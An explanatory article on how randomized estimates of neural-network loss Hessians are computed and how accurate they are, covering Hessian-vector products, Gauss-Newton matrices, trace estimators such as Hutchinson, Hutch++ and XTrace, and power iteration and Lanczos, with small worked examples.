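# How trustworthy are randomized Hessian estimates for studying the loss landscapes of large models?

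## What is the loss Hessian, and why must it be estimated?

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. The loss is a number measuring how badly the network fits its training data, and the parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to reduce it. The first derivatives give the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and the second derivatives give its curvature, which is how fast that slope changes as the parameters change. Researchers use curvature to explain why training runs are stable or unstable, to argue that some trained networks will do better than others on new data, and to trace a model's outputs back to its training examples. Nobody can compute the whole matrix for a modern language model, so researchers rely on estimates, most of which come from multiplying the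 matrix by random vectors.

The loss is an average over n training examples, L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where θ is the list of N parameters, f is the network, and ℓ compares the network's output on input xᵢ with the target yᵢ. The gradient g lists the N first derivatives ∂L/∂θⱼ. The Hessian H is an N × N matrix whose entry in row j and column k is ∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ, the rate at which the slope along parameter j changes as parameter k increases.

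### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and its only training example has input 1 and target 4. With squared error, the loss is L = ½(ab − 4)². The gradient is (b(ab − 4), a(ab − 4)). The Hessian H has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 4 off the diagonal. At a = b = 1, the output is 1, the loss is 4.5, the gradient is (−3, −3), and H has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1).

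An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only stretches or flips, so that Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Here H has eigenvalue 3 along (1, −1) and eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1). For a small step d, the loss is roughly L + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd. The slope along (1, −1) is zero, so a step of length 0.1 in that direction, which raises a and lowers b, changes the loss only through the curvature, which raises it by 0.015. A step of the same length along (1, 1) lowers the loss by about 0.424 through the slope and by another 0.005 through the curvature, because a negative eigenvalue means the surface bends downwards.

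Two summaries of H are common in the literature. Sharpness, or λ_max, is the largest eigenvalue, here 3. It limits how fast a network can learn, because gradient descent with step size η overshoots further at each step along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 2. Dividing it by N gives the average curvature over all directions. Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace, so it can be small even when there is a lot of curvature.

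Training would move these weights to something like a = b = 2, where the output is 4 and the loss is zero. There, both rows of H are (4, 4), and its eigenvalues are 8 and 0. One eigenvalue is zero because any pair of weights whose product is 4 fits the example equally well, so the minima form a curve along which the loss is flat. Large networks have many flat directions like this.

### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody can store

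A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 200 exabytes, or half that using the matrix's symmetry. The number of operations needed to find all the eigenvalues grows as the cube of the number of parameters, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second the computation would take roughly eleven million years.

The product Hv, by contrast, is a vector with only N entries, and Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute it without forming H. The derivation starts from the gradient at θ + rv, which differs from the gradient at θ by rHv plus terms of order r². Subtracting the two gradients and dividing by r approximates Hv. In the two-weight network, with v = (1, 0) and r = 0.01, the gradient moves from (−3, −3) to (−2.99, −3.0199), so the estimate is (1, −1.99), while the exact product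 is (1, −2), the first column of H. A smaller r reduces this error only up to a point, because subtracting two nearly identical gradients loses most of their significant digits.

Pearlmutter eliminated r by taking the limit. Hv is exactly the derivative of the gradient along v, so one can compute it by applying the ordinary rules of differentiation to each line of the program that computes the gradient. This gives the exact product with about as much work as computing a gradient. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software package for measuring curvature, uses an equivalent method. It computes the single number gᵀv and then differentiates it with respect to θ, which gives Hv because v does not depend on θ.

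In practice, computing a Hessian-vector product takes close to the time theory predicts. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, timed the product on an image network (ResNet34) and two transformers (ViT and BERT). It took two to three times as long as a gradient in the framework JAX, and four to five times as long for the transformers in PyTorch. The largest models are harder to handle because their parameters are spread over many processors, and the standard routines require each processor to collect all of them. To avoid this, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, went back to subtracting gradients, one computed at θ + εv and the other at θ − εv. They applied this method to a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI.

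Multiplying the Hessian H by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of H, so recovering the whole matrix for a 7-billion-parameter model would take 7 billion products. Researchers can compute only a few dozen to a few thousand, so they use random vectors to estimate properties of H instead. The Hutchinson estimator averages vᵀHv over random vectors v to estimate the trace, and stochastic Lanczos quadrature multiplies by H repeatedly, starting from a random vector, to estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed.

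### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual

The parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs z. Differentiating twice by the chain rule therefore splits the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀSᵢJᵢ and R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ.

Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters on example i, and Sᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is what the Hessian would be if the network were a linear function of its parameters. The residual R contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, ∇²zₖ, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

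G has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. For any direction v, vᵀGv is an average of terms (Jᵢv)ᵀSᵢ(Jᵢv), and none of these can be negative because squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss of language models) both curve upwards in the outputs. R can have negative eigenvalues, because the errors that weight it can have either sign. At a = b = 1 in the small network, G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and R has rows (0, −3) and (−3, 0). G has its largest eigenvalue, 2, in the direction (1, 1), but the true curvature in that direction is −1. Anyone who used G in place of H at this point would mistake a direction of downward curvature for the direction of greatest upward curvature.

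At a = b = 2 the error is zero, so R vanishes and G equals H. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this happens more generally. R is negligible when the model fits nearly every training example, and also when the network is so wide that its outputs stay almost linear in the parameters throughout training. A zero gradient of the average loss does not guarantee that R is negligible, because errors on individual examples can cancel in g but still contribute to R. In networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, which passes positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, the blocks of R within a single layer vanish but the terms linking different layers remain. The two-weight network shows the same pattern, with zeros on the diagonal of R and −3 off it. Language models do not meet the first condition, a close fit to nearly every training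 example, because no model can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty.

Many optimizers and theoretical analyses still drop R. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, found a case where dropping it misleads. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings H into every update. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU units and networks with the smoother GELU units both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse. The difference comes from R. Automatic differentiation assigns ReLU a second derivative of zero everywhere, including at its kink, so a computed Hessian misses any curvature there. When Dauphin and colleagues gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, or removed GELU's, the effect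 of the penalty changed accordingly.

G is still useful. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter language model and, at every tenth of the run, replaced its loss with a quadratic built from G. The quadratic was accurate only locally, and it stayed accurate for longer when built late in training. From checkpoints at 80% of training or later, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for 5 to 10% of the training budget. From checkpoints in the first half, it stayed accurate for less than 2% of the budget.

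### The spectrum of a trained network

The Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks follow a pattern. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun (2016) reported a mass of eigenvalues around zero, usually called the bulk, and a few large ones, called the outliers. Sagun and Evci (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, reported that adding parameters only enlarges the bulk, while changing the data moves only the outliers. Their networks had thousands of parameters. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) found the same pattern in an image classifier with 28 million parameters, with about as many outliers as classes. He also found that the outliers came from G and most of the bulk from R.

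*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) describes a simple mathematical reason for the shape. Adding a matrix with a few large eigenvalues to a large random matrix gives a sum that keeps those few large eigenvalues, while its other eigenvalues look like those of the random matrix. If the random part grows, the outliers eventually become indistinguishable from the bulk. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, worked out where the outliers come from. With C classes there is one top outlier, then a group of C − 1, then a small cluster of C(C − 1), which for ten classes makes 1, 9 and 90. Each group disappears when one subtracts the matching average of gradients over classes.

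Eigenvalues near zero can matter collectively. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that more than 99.99% of eigenvalues in image classifiers were close to zero. Yet in one trained network, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the sum of absolute eigenvalues. They also found that the outliers depend on the network's design, since batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, largely suppresses them.

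Negative eigenvalues persist after training, and their size depends on how well the model fits. Sagun had found them to be orders of magnitude smaller than the positive ones. On ImageNet, however, Ghorbani and colleagues measured a total of 0.434 for the negative eigenvalues against 0.449 for the positive, and suspected that Sagun's result reflected tiny datasets that a network can fit perfectly. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* supports this explanation. In its 2019 experiments, the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the training loss, as expected if they come from R.

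Language models show the same broad pattern, but with many more outliers. In the model that Meterez and colleagues studied, there were often about as many outliers as vocabulary entries (8,192), and they came mostly from the layer that turns internal activations into word predictions. The remaining eigenvalues fell off as a power law. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports exponential decay for the Gauss-Newton matrix of a trained network, so the form of the tail probably varies between models. Language models also clearly have negative eigenvalues. After rescaling H by the step sizes that the Adam optimizer assigns to each parameter, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a medium batch size, and larger than the positive ones at a big batch size. Granziol and Juarev found very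 large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-parameter model too, though they used only ten rounds of multiplication.

### What rests on the estimates

Three kinds of claim depend on these numbers. The first is that networks in flat regions of the loss generalize better to data they were not trained on. The second concerns basins, the connected regions around a trained model where the loss stays low. Their size and shape might show how easily further training would undo what the model has learned. The third uses influence functions, which multiply a gradient by the inverse of H to estimate how an output would change if one training example were given more or less weight.

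People working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, care about the Hessian because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. They also want evidence from the parameters about which documents contributed to a harmful answer, or whether a trained-in refusal would survive fine-tuning. Granziol and Juarev list finding harmful or mislabelled data among the uses of curvature at scale. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) applies curvature to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The Hessian is then taken with respect to the vector's 3,584 or 4,096 entries, and its eigenvalues still have to be estimated.

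An accurate estimate does not make such a claim true. In the two-weight network, the weights (4, 1) and (2, 2) give the same output on every input, but the sharpness is 17 at (4, 1) and 8 at (2, 2). Both figures are exact, and the difference between them cannot matter for generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) rescales H by the size of the parameters to reduce this ambiguity. The data can also affect sharpness. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) proved in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* that, in linear classifiers trained with squared error, sharpness is related to the share of examples in the largest class. Describing basins raises a similar problem, since the minima of the two-weight network form a curve with no single lowest point. Sagun and Evci warned that the usual picture of wide and narrow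 basins may mislead for this reason.

### Five sources of error

Whether the estimate is accurate in the first place depends on five things.

1. Random probes give different answers from one draw to the next: in the two-weight network at a = b = 1, vᵀHv is −2 for the probe (1, 1) and 6 for (1, −1), while the trace is 2.
2. Too few iterations leave the small eigenvalues blurred together, and Meterez and colleagues needed 1,200 products to resolve values about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.
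3. A sample of the data has its own Hessian, and in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) the top curvatures found on eight fixed batches typically fell to about 0.79 of their value on fresh ones.
4. Arithmetic with limited digits corrupts each product, with typical errors that Granziol and Juarev put at around 10⁻⁵ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones when they subtract gradients.
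5. Substitution of another matrix for H, such as G or a version that treats each layer separately, can change the answer outright: when Granziol and Juarev ignored all curvature between layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the relative error in Hv averaged 94%.

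## How large is the random error of a trace estimate?

A single probe with random signs estimates the trace of the two-weight network's Hessian as either −2 or 6, when the true value is 2. Averaging over more probes shrinks the error, and a short derivation shows that the number needed depends on the matrix's eigenvalues and hardly at all on its size. A dozen probes can be enough for the Gauss-Newton matrix of a model with billions of parameters, while thousands can be too few for a small Hessian whose positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel.

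### The variance of the Hutchinson estimator

The product vᵀHv is the sum of Hⱼₖvⱼvₖ over all pairs of parameters j and k. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then vⱼvₖ has expected value 0 when j and k differ and 1 when they are the same. The expected value of vᵀHv is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the trace. The Hutchinson estimator is the mean of vᵀHv over m such random vectors, called probes. It is unbiased for any H, with or without negative eigenvalues.

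Researchers usually fill v with random signs (+1 or −1) or with Gaussian numbers. With signs, vⱼ² is always exactly 1, so the diagonal of H contributes no error. As *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) sets out, the error of one probe is then 2Σⱼ﹤ₖ Hⱼₖvⱼvₖ. The products vⱼvₖ for different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and for m probes

Var = (2/m)(‖H‖_F² − Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ²).

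For Gaussian probes it is easier to work along the eigenvectors of H. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so its components uᵢ along the eigenvectors are again independent Gaussian numbers, and vᵀHv = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ². Each uᵢ² has variance 2, which gives

Var = (2/m) Σᵢ λᵢ² = (2/m)‖H‖_F².

In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the squares of all four entries of H sum to 10, and the squares of the two diagonal entries sum to 2. A single sign probe has a standard deviation of √(2(10 − 2)) = 4, which matches its two possible estimates, −2 and 6, since each is 4 away from the true trace of 2. A single Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of √(2 × 10), or about 4.5. Sign probes never have a larger standard deviation than Gaussian probes, and they are exact when H is diagonal. With either kind, the error of an average over m probes falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many probes.

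### A bound for matrices without negative eigenvalues

The Gauss-Newton matrix G has no negative eigenvalues, and none of its eigenvalues exceeds λ_max. The sum of their squares is therefore at most λ_max times their sum, which is λ_max · tr G. Putting this into the Gaussian variance and dividing the standard deviation by the trace gives

relative standard error ≤ √(2λ_max / (m · tr G)).

For a given number of probes, the bound depends on tr G/λ_max, roughly the number of directions whose curvature is comparable to the largest, and not on the number of parameters. The worst case is a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue, where the ratio is 1 and the bound is √(2/m), or 141% for one probe. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) quotes this worst case as the general guarantee. The two-weight network at a = b = 2 is an example of this case. Its trace is 8, and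 a sign probe returns either 0 or 16. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for estimates of the individual diagonal entries of H. If the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, the variance summed over all the entries has a ceiling that does not grow with N, though the estimate of any one small entry can still be mostly noise.

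Real networks are far from the worst case. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) measured the average curvature tr G/N and λ_max for two image classifiers and three language models. They obtained λ_max by sketching, which compresses the matrix with random projections. The traces below are their averages multiplied by the rounded parameter counts. The two middle columns apply the bound, and the last column is their reported standard error divided by their estimate.

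| Model | tr G | λ_max | Probe error, 1 probe, at most | Probe error, 1,600 probes, at most | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14,500 | 270 | 19% | 0.48% | under 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20,400 | 470 | 21% | 0.54% | 1.3% |
| OPT 1.3B | 12,100 | 780 | 36% | 0.90% | 3.8% |
| Llama-1 7B | 39,800 | 1,600 | 28% | 0.71% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 573,000 | 5,600 | 14% | 0.35% | 1.6% |

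Averaging over 100 probes divides the one-probe errors by ten, to between 1.4% and 3.6%. Thirteen probes are enough to bring the probe error below 10% for every model in the table.

The reported standard errors are mostly larger than the bound allows, by a factor of 17 for Llama-1. Klochkov and Liu averaged 1,600 evaluations and drew a new batch of data and a new probe for each one, so their standard errors include the variation between batches. For Llama-1, they imply that a single evaluation had a standard deviation of 4.7 times the mean. Probing the full-data matrix could account for a standard deviation of at most 0.28 times the mean. Squaring both numbers shows that more than 99% of the variance came from the data. Some of that variance is still probe noise in a sense, because a small batch's matrix has its curvature concentrated in fewer directions than the full-data matrix, which makes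 each probe noisier. But more probes on one fixed batch would not have revealed the variation between batches.

For the language models, the actual probe error is smaller than the bound. Klochkov and Liu also estimated ‖G‖_F, and with their values the exact formula gives a one-probe error of 34% for OPT, 13% for Llama-1 and 6% for Mistral. Their Frobenius norms for the two ResNets, about 25,500 and 26,700, are larger than the corresponding traces, which is impossible for a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so either the norms or the traces must be wrong. The norms are probably wrong, because a norm of 25,500 would have given the ResNet-18 trace a standard error of at least 6%, and the reported standard error is under 0.4%.

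Using random signs instead of Gaussian numbers would probably not have helped much. If the curvature of OPT were spread evenly over its parameters, the squared diagonal entries of G would sum to about 0.1, compared with 8.6 million for the squares of all its entries. Signs help much only if a few parameters have very large diagonal entries.

A standard error gives little information about how far off an estimate from a single probe can be. The survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) gives guarantees that hold for every matrix without negative eigenvalues. Translated from the Frobenius norm to the trace, they put the estimate within a factor of 100 of the true value with a probability of at least 92% for one Gaussian probe, 99% for two and 99.9% for three. Unless something is known about the matrix's eigenvalues,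 two or three probes therefore give only a very rough check of the trace's order of magnitude.

### What cancellation does to the full Hessian

The bound fails for H itself, because negative eigenvalues reduce the trace while their squares still add to the variance. For example, a matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues of +1 and 990 of −1 has a trace of 10 and a squared Frobenius norm of 1,990. An estimate from one Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of √3,980, or about 63, so reducing the standard error to 1, which is 10% of the trace, takes about 4,000 probes. The matrix has only 1,990 rows, so multiplying it by each coordinate vector would give the exact trace with about half as many matrix-vector products.

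Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, measure the risk from cancellation with the ratio κ = ‖H‖_F/|tr H|. With m probes, the relative standard error is at most κ√(2/m). κ cannot exceed 1 if H has no negative eigenvalues, but it can be arbitrarily large when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, and it is 4.5 in the example. When κ is much larger than 1, they recommend using more probes or estimating a different quantity, such as ‖H‖_F². Averaging ‖Hv‖² over the same probes v estimates ‖H‖_F² without cancellation, because it is a sum of squares.

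In a trained network, the positive and negative eigenvalues of the Hessian can nearly cancel. Ghorbani and colleagues measured positive and negative totals on ImageNet that sum to a trace of 0.015. An error equal to 3% of the positive total would change that trace by 90%. Even a good estimate of such a trace, reported as the network's "flatness", is a small difference between two much larger totals.

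Comparing two checkpoints also involves a subtraction, but using the same probes for both is a simple way to reduce the error. The difference between the estimates is then itself a Hutchinson estimate of tr(H₁ − H₂), and with Gaussian probes its variance is (2/m)‖H₁ − H₂‖_F². If the two Hessians are similar, this is far smaller than the sum of the two estimates' variances, which is what independent probes would give.

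### Hutch++ and XTrace

The large eigenvalues cause most of the probe error because the variance depends on the squares of the eigenvalues. They are also the easiest to find, since multiplying a random vector by the matrix turns it towards their eigenvectors. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) uses this to remove most of the error. Its algorithm has four steps, using m matrix-vector products in total.

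1. Multiply the matrix by m/3 random vectors.
2. Turn the results into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q, which roughly span the directions of largest curvature.
3. Multiply the matrix by each column q and add up the values qᵀHq. This gives the part of the trace inside the span of Q exactly.
4. Draw m/3 new probes, remove the part of each that lies in the span of Q, and use them to estimate the rest of the trace in the ordinary way.

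Suppose H has no negative eigenvalues and Q captures the k largest exactly. The next eigenvalue is at most tr H/k, since k eigenvalues at least as large come before it. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues then sum to at most (tr H)²/k, so ℓ probes estimate the remainder with an error of order tr H/√(kℓ). Making both k and ℓ proportional to m gives a relative error of order 1/m, compared with 1/√m for plain probing. A relative error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector products, while plain probing takes 1/ε². Meyer and colleagues show that an imperfect Q is good enough, and that no method relying on such products can improve on 1/ε by more than a logarithmic factor.

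When Hutch++ uses Gaussian vectors in its first step, its relative standard error is provably at most 4/(m − 2), where m is the number of products. In the worst case, 1% accuracy takes 402 products, compared with 20,000 for plain Gaussian probes. Real networks are far from the worst case, so Hutch++ has less of an advantage on them. Its bound is lower than the plain method's bound from λ_max only above roughly 130 products for OPT 1.3B and 820 for Mistral 7B. At those points, both methods already guarantee an error of about 3% for OPT and 0.5% for Mistral.

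*XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) gets more out of each matrix-vector product by using every random vector both to find Q and as a probe, whereas Hutch++ uses separate vectors for each purpose. It multiplies the matrix by m/2 random vectors, builds Q from the results and multiplies the matrix by Q. It then leaves out one random vector at a time, using the others to find the large directions and the one left out to probe the remainder, and averages the m/2 resulting estimates. Each estimate can be derived algebraically from the products already computed, so the total stays at m.

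How much this helps depends on the spectrum. In tests on matrices with 1,000 rows, Epperly, Tropp and Webber found plain probing competitive only when the eigenvalues were nearly equal. On a matrix with 50 eigenvalues of 1 and 950 of 0.001, XTrace reached a relative error of 0.01% with about 120 products and Hutch++ with about 160. Plain Gaussian probes would still have an error of about 1.8% after 120 products. The improvement appears once Q is large enough to capture all 50 directions with eigenvalue 1, which takes XTrace a little over 100 products.

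The matrix in this example has a few large eigenvalues and thousands of tiny ones, as a trained network's Hessian does, but its tiny eigenvalues contribute only 2% of the trace. In a network they may contribute most of it. Meyer and colleagues tested power-law spectra with 5,000 eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues fell off as 1/i², the Frobenius norm was 0.63 of the trace, and when they fell off as 1/√i, it was 0.02. With the slower decay, plain probes are already accurate, and Hutch++ did no worse. The language models that Klochkov and Liu studied lie in between, with ratios of 0.24 for OPT, 0.09 for Llama-1 and 0.04 for Mistral. In OPT, the squared eigenvalues sum to 14 times λ_max², so removing the seven largest eigenvalues would remove at most half of the variance.

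Plain probes are the sensible choice for a 10% estimate of tr G. Hutch++ and XTrace are worth using for accuracies near 1% or better, or when a few dozen eigenvalues account for most of the squared curvature. They need more memory because they store all the columns of Q at once, and each column takes 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter. They also need every product to come from the same matrix, so the batch can't change between products.

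Several variants relax one or another of these limits:

- *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) divides the products between the two phases as it goes and stops once it meets a chosen tolerance.
- Its Nyström++ method, and the XNysTrace method of Epperly, Tropp and Webber, need only one round of products, but they work only without negative eigenvalues. XNysTrace was often the most accurate in their tests, though a long tail of small eigenvalues could make it perform poorly.
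- *BOLT* (2025) reports better results than Hutch++ when the spectrum is nearly flat.

None of these methods solves the problem of positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancelling in the trace. For matrices with negative eigenvalues, the error guarantee of Hutch++ is relative to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, which is 1,990 in the earlier example, rather than the trace, which is 10. All the eigenvalues in that example have the same magnitude, so there are no directions with larger eigenvalues to remove.

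### Traces of single layers

Researchers often want to know which layers contribute most to the curvature. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh estimate every layer's trace at once. They draw one random sign vector z for the whole network, compute w = Hz, and split both vectors by layer. The dot product of a layer's parts of z and w is an unbiased estimate of that layer's trace, because the terms linking it to other layers average to zero. Ten probes therefore require ten Hessian-vector products in total, however many layers there are.

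Those linking terms still add noise. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's variance formula is for probes confined to one layer, and it includes only the curvature within that layer. In the one-pass version, the variance of a layer's estimate is larger by (1/m) times the sum of the squared entries that link the layer to all the others. If each weight in the two-weight network counts as a layer, the first layer's trace at a = b = 1 is 1. The formula gives a variance of zero because the layer's block has a single entry, but the one-pass estimate is 1 − 2z₁z₂, which is either −1 or 3. This noise may be considerable in large models, given that Granziol and Juarev found a 94% error in Hv when they ignored the curvature between layers. Probing the layers one at a time removes this noise but requires one Hessian-vector product per layer for each probe. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads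 via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this for chosen groups of parameters in a language model by treating the loss as a function of that group alone.

Shared weights can cause a worse error. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions, and a recurrent layer applies them at many time steps. If a program treats each use as a separate set of weights, estimates the trace for each and adds up the results, it misses the curvature between uses. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh show that the resulting bias can have either sign. Suppose a and b in the small network were one weight w, used twice. The loss would be ½(w² − 4)², and its curvature at w = 1 is −2. Treating the two uses as separate weights gives 1 + 1 = 2, which has the wrong sign. Using more probes would reduce the random error but not this bias. Adding up the gradient contributions from all uses before differentiating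 a second time avoids the bias, and automatic differentiation does this by default when the program stores the weights as one parameter.

The two authors recommend five to ten probes for monitoring a training run. In two image classifiers with batches of 128, they found that it took five to ten probes for the probe variance to equal the variance between batches. They call the benefit of further probes negligible, which is a little strong, since eliminating the probe noise at that point would still cut the total standard error by 29%. Larger batches vary less, so matching their variance would take more probes.

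Noisy trace estimates were good enough to detect when a network starts memorizing wrong labels. A detector using ten probes every 100 training steps raised an alarm in 179 of 180 runs with corrupted labels and in 16 of 120 clean runs. Its threshold came from clean runs measured with the same ten-probe estimator, so the baseline already included the noise. A detector of this kind only needs the estimated trace to shift by more than its usual scatter, so the value itself can be inaccurate.

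### How many probes published studies use

The number of probes varies more than a hundredfold between papers, and differences in target accuracy do not explain why. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used 10 probes. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), which ranks the layers of language models by their traces, plots its error against the number of sign probes and reports rapid convergence beyond 16. The random error of the Hutchinson estimator has no such threshold. It falls to a quarter of the one-probe error at 16 probes and an eighth at 64, and whether a quarter is small enough depends on the layer's eigenvalues. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) used 100 sign probes and gives no standard error in its description of the procedure. Klochkov and Liu used 1,600 evaluations and do report standard errors. *How Well Do Large-Scale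 Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compares the traces of training checkpoints using Gaussian probes, although sign probes would have taken the same compute and could not have had a larger variance.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) avoids Hessian-vector products. It studies masked language models, which predict a word removed from a text. Its method samples words for the gap from the model's own predictions and averages the squared length of the gradient of each sampled word's log-probability. This average estimates tr G, which equals tr H only if the model's predictions match the true distribution of the text. The study used 10,000 contexts with 50 sampled words each. The method has no probe noise, but sampling contexts and words adds other noise.

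An error bar requires no extra Hessian-vector products. If the m probes give the values t₁, …, tₘ with mean t̄, the standard error of the mean is √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²/(m(m − 1))). With ten probes, the standard error is itself uncertain by about a quarter. XTrace's error can be estimated similarly, from the scatter of its leave-one-out values. Because these values are not independent, the estimate tends to be slightly too small. In one test from quantum physics, Epperly, Tropp and Webber found it within a factor of 3.2 of the true error. If every probe uses the same batch, either error bar covers only the error in estimating the trace of that batch's Hessian, and excludes the difference between that Hessian and the Hessian of the full training loss.

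## How much of the eigenvalue spectrum can random probes recover?

Two networks can have the same trace even if one has a few steep directions and the other has millions of shallow ones. To tell such cases apart, researchers estimate the largest eigenvalues, or the spectral density, which is the distribution of all N eigenvalues. Both estimates start from a random vector and multiply it by H repeatedly. A few dozen products usually locate the ends of the spectrum well, but they reveal little about the billions of eigenvalues near zero, except that these are small compared with the largest.

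### Power iteration

The simplest way to find a large eigenvalue is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The estimate is vᵀHv, where v is the current unit vector.

The two-weight network at a = b = 1 has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Multiplying (1, 0) repeatedly by the Hessian gives (1, −2), (5, −4) and (13, −14), ignoring rescaling. The four vectors, including the starting one, give estimates of 1, 2.6, 2.95 and 2.995 for the eigenvalue 3. The factor by which the error shrinks at each step approaches 9, the square of the ratio between the two eigenvalues' magnitudes.

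The starting vector should be random. Power iteration started from (1, 1), which is an eigenvector, would return −1 at every step. Epperly and colleagues explain that every fixed starting vector fails this way for some matrix, and that nobody has found a deterministic method nearly as fast as power iteration from a random start. Gaussian vectors are safer than random signs here because half of the sign vectors in two dimensions are multiples of (1, 1).

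Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, whatever its sign. If a Hessian's extreme eigenvalues are 50 and −80, it returns −80. Finding the sharpness, 50, takes a second run on H + 80I, whose eigenvalues are those of H shifted up by 80. Anyone who reports the output of power iteration as sharpness should check its sign.

### The Lanczos recurrence

Power iteration discards every vector except the last. The Lanczos algorithm gets more out of the same products by combining all of them. It begins with a random vector q₁ of length 1 and repeats three operations for j = 1, 2, and so on:

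1. Compute Hqⱼ and the number αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ.
2. Subtract the components along the last two vectors, leaving r = Hqⱼ − αⱼqⱼ − βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁ (at j = 1 there is no earlier vector to subtract).
3. Set βⱼ to the length of r, and set qⱼ₊₁ = r/βⱼ.

In exact arithmetic, the symmetry of H makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, including those that step 2 does not use. After m products, the α values on the diagonal and the β values beside it form an m × m matrix T. The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, estimate those of H.

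For example, suppose H is the diagonal matrix with entries 8, 1, 0 and −1, which are also its eigenvalues. Starting from q₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 gives Hq₁ = (8, 1, 0, −1)/2 and α₁ = 2. Subtracting 2q₁ leaves (6, −1, −2, −3)/2, whose length is β₁ = √12.5, or about 3.54. Dividing by this length gives q₂, and a second product with H gives α₂ = 5.6. T now has rows (2, 3.54) and (3.54, 5.6), and its eigenvalues are 7.77 and −0.17. A third step gives Ritz values of 7.999, 0.77 and −0.85, and a fourth recovers all four eigenvalues exactly.

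After three steps, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue is within 0.02% of the true value. The other two Ritz values, 0.77 and −0.85, are not eigenvalues, and no Ritz value equals the true eigenvalue 0.

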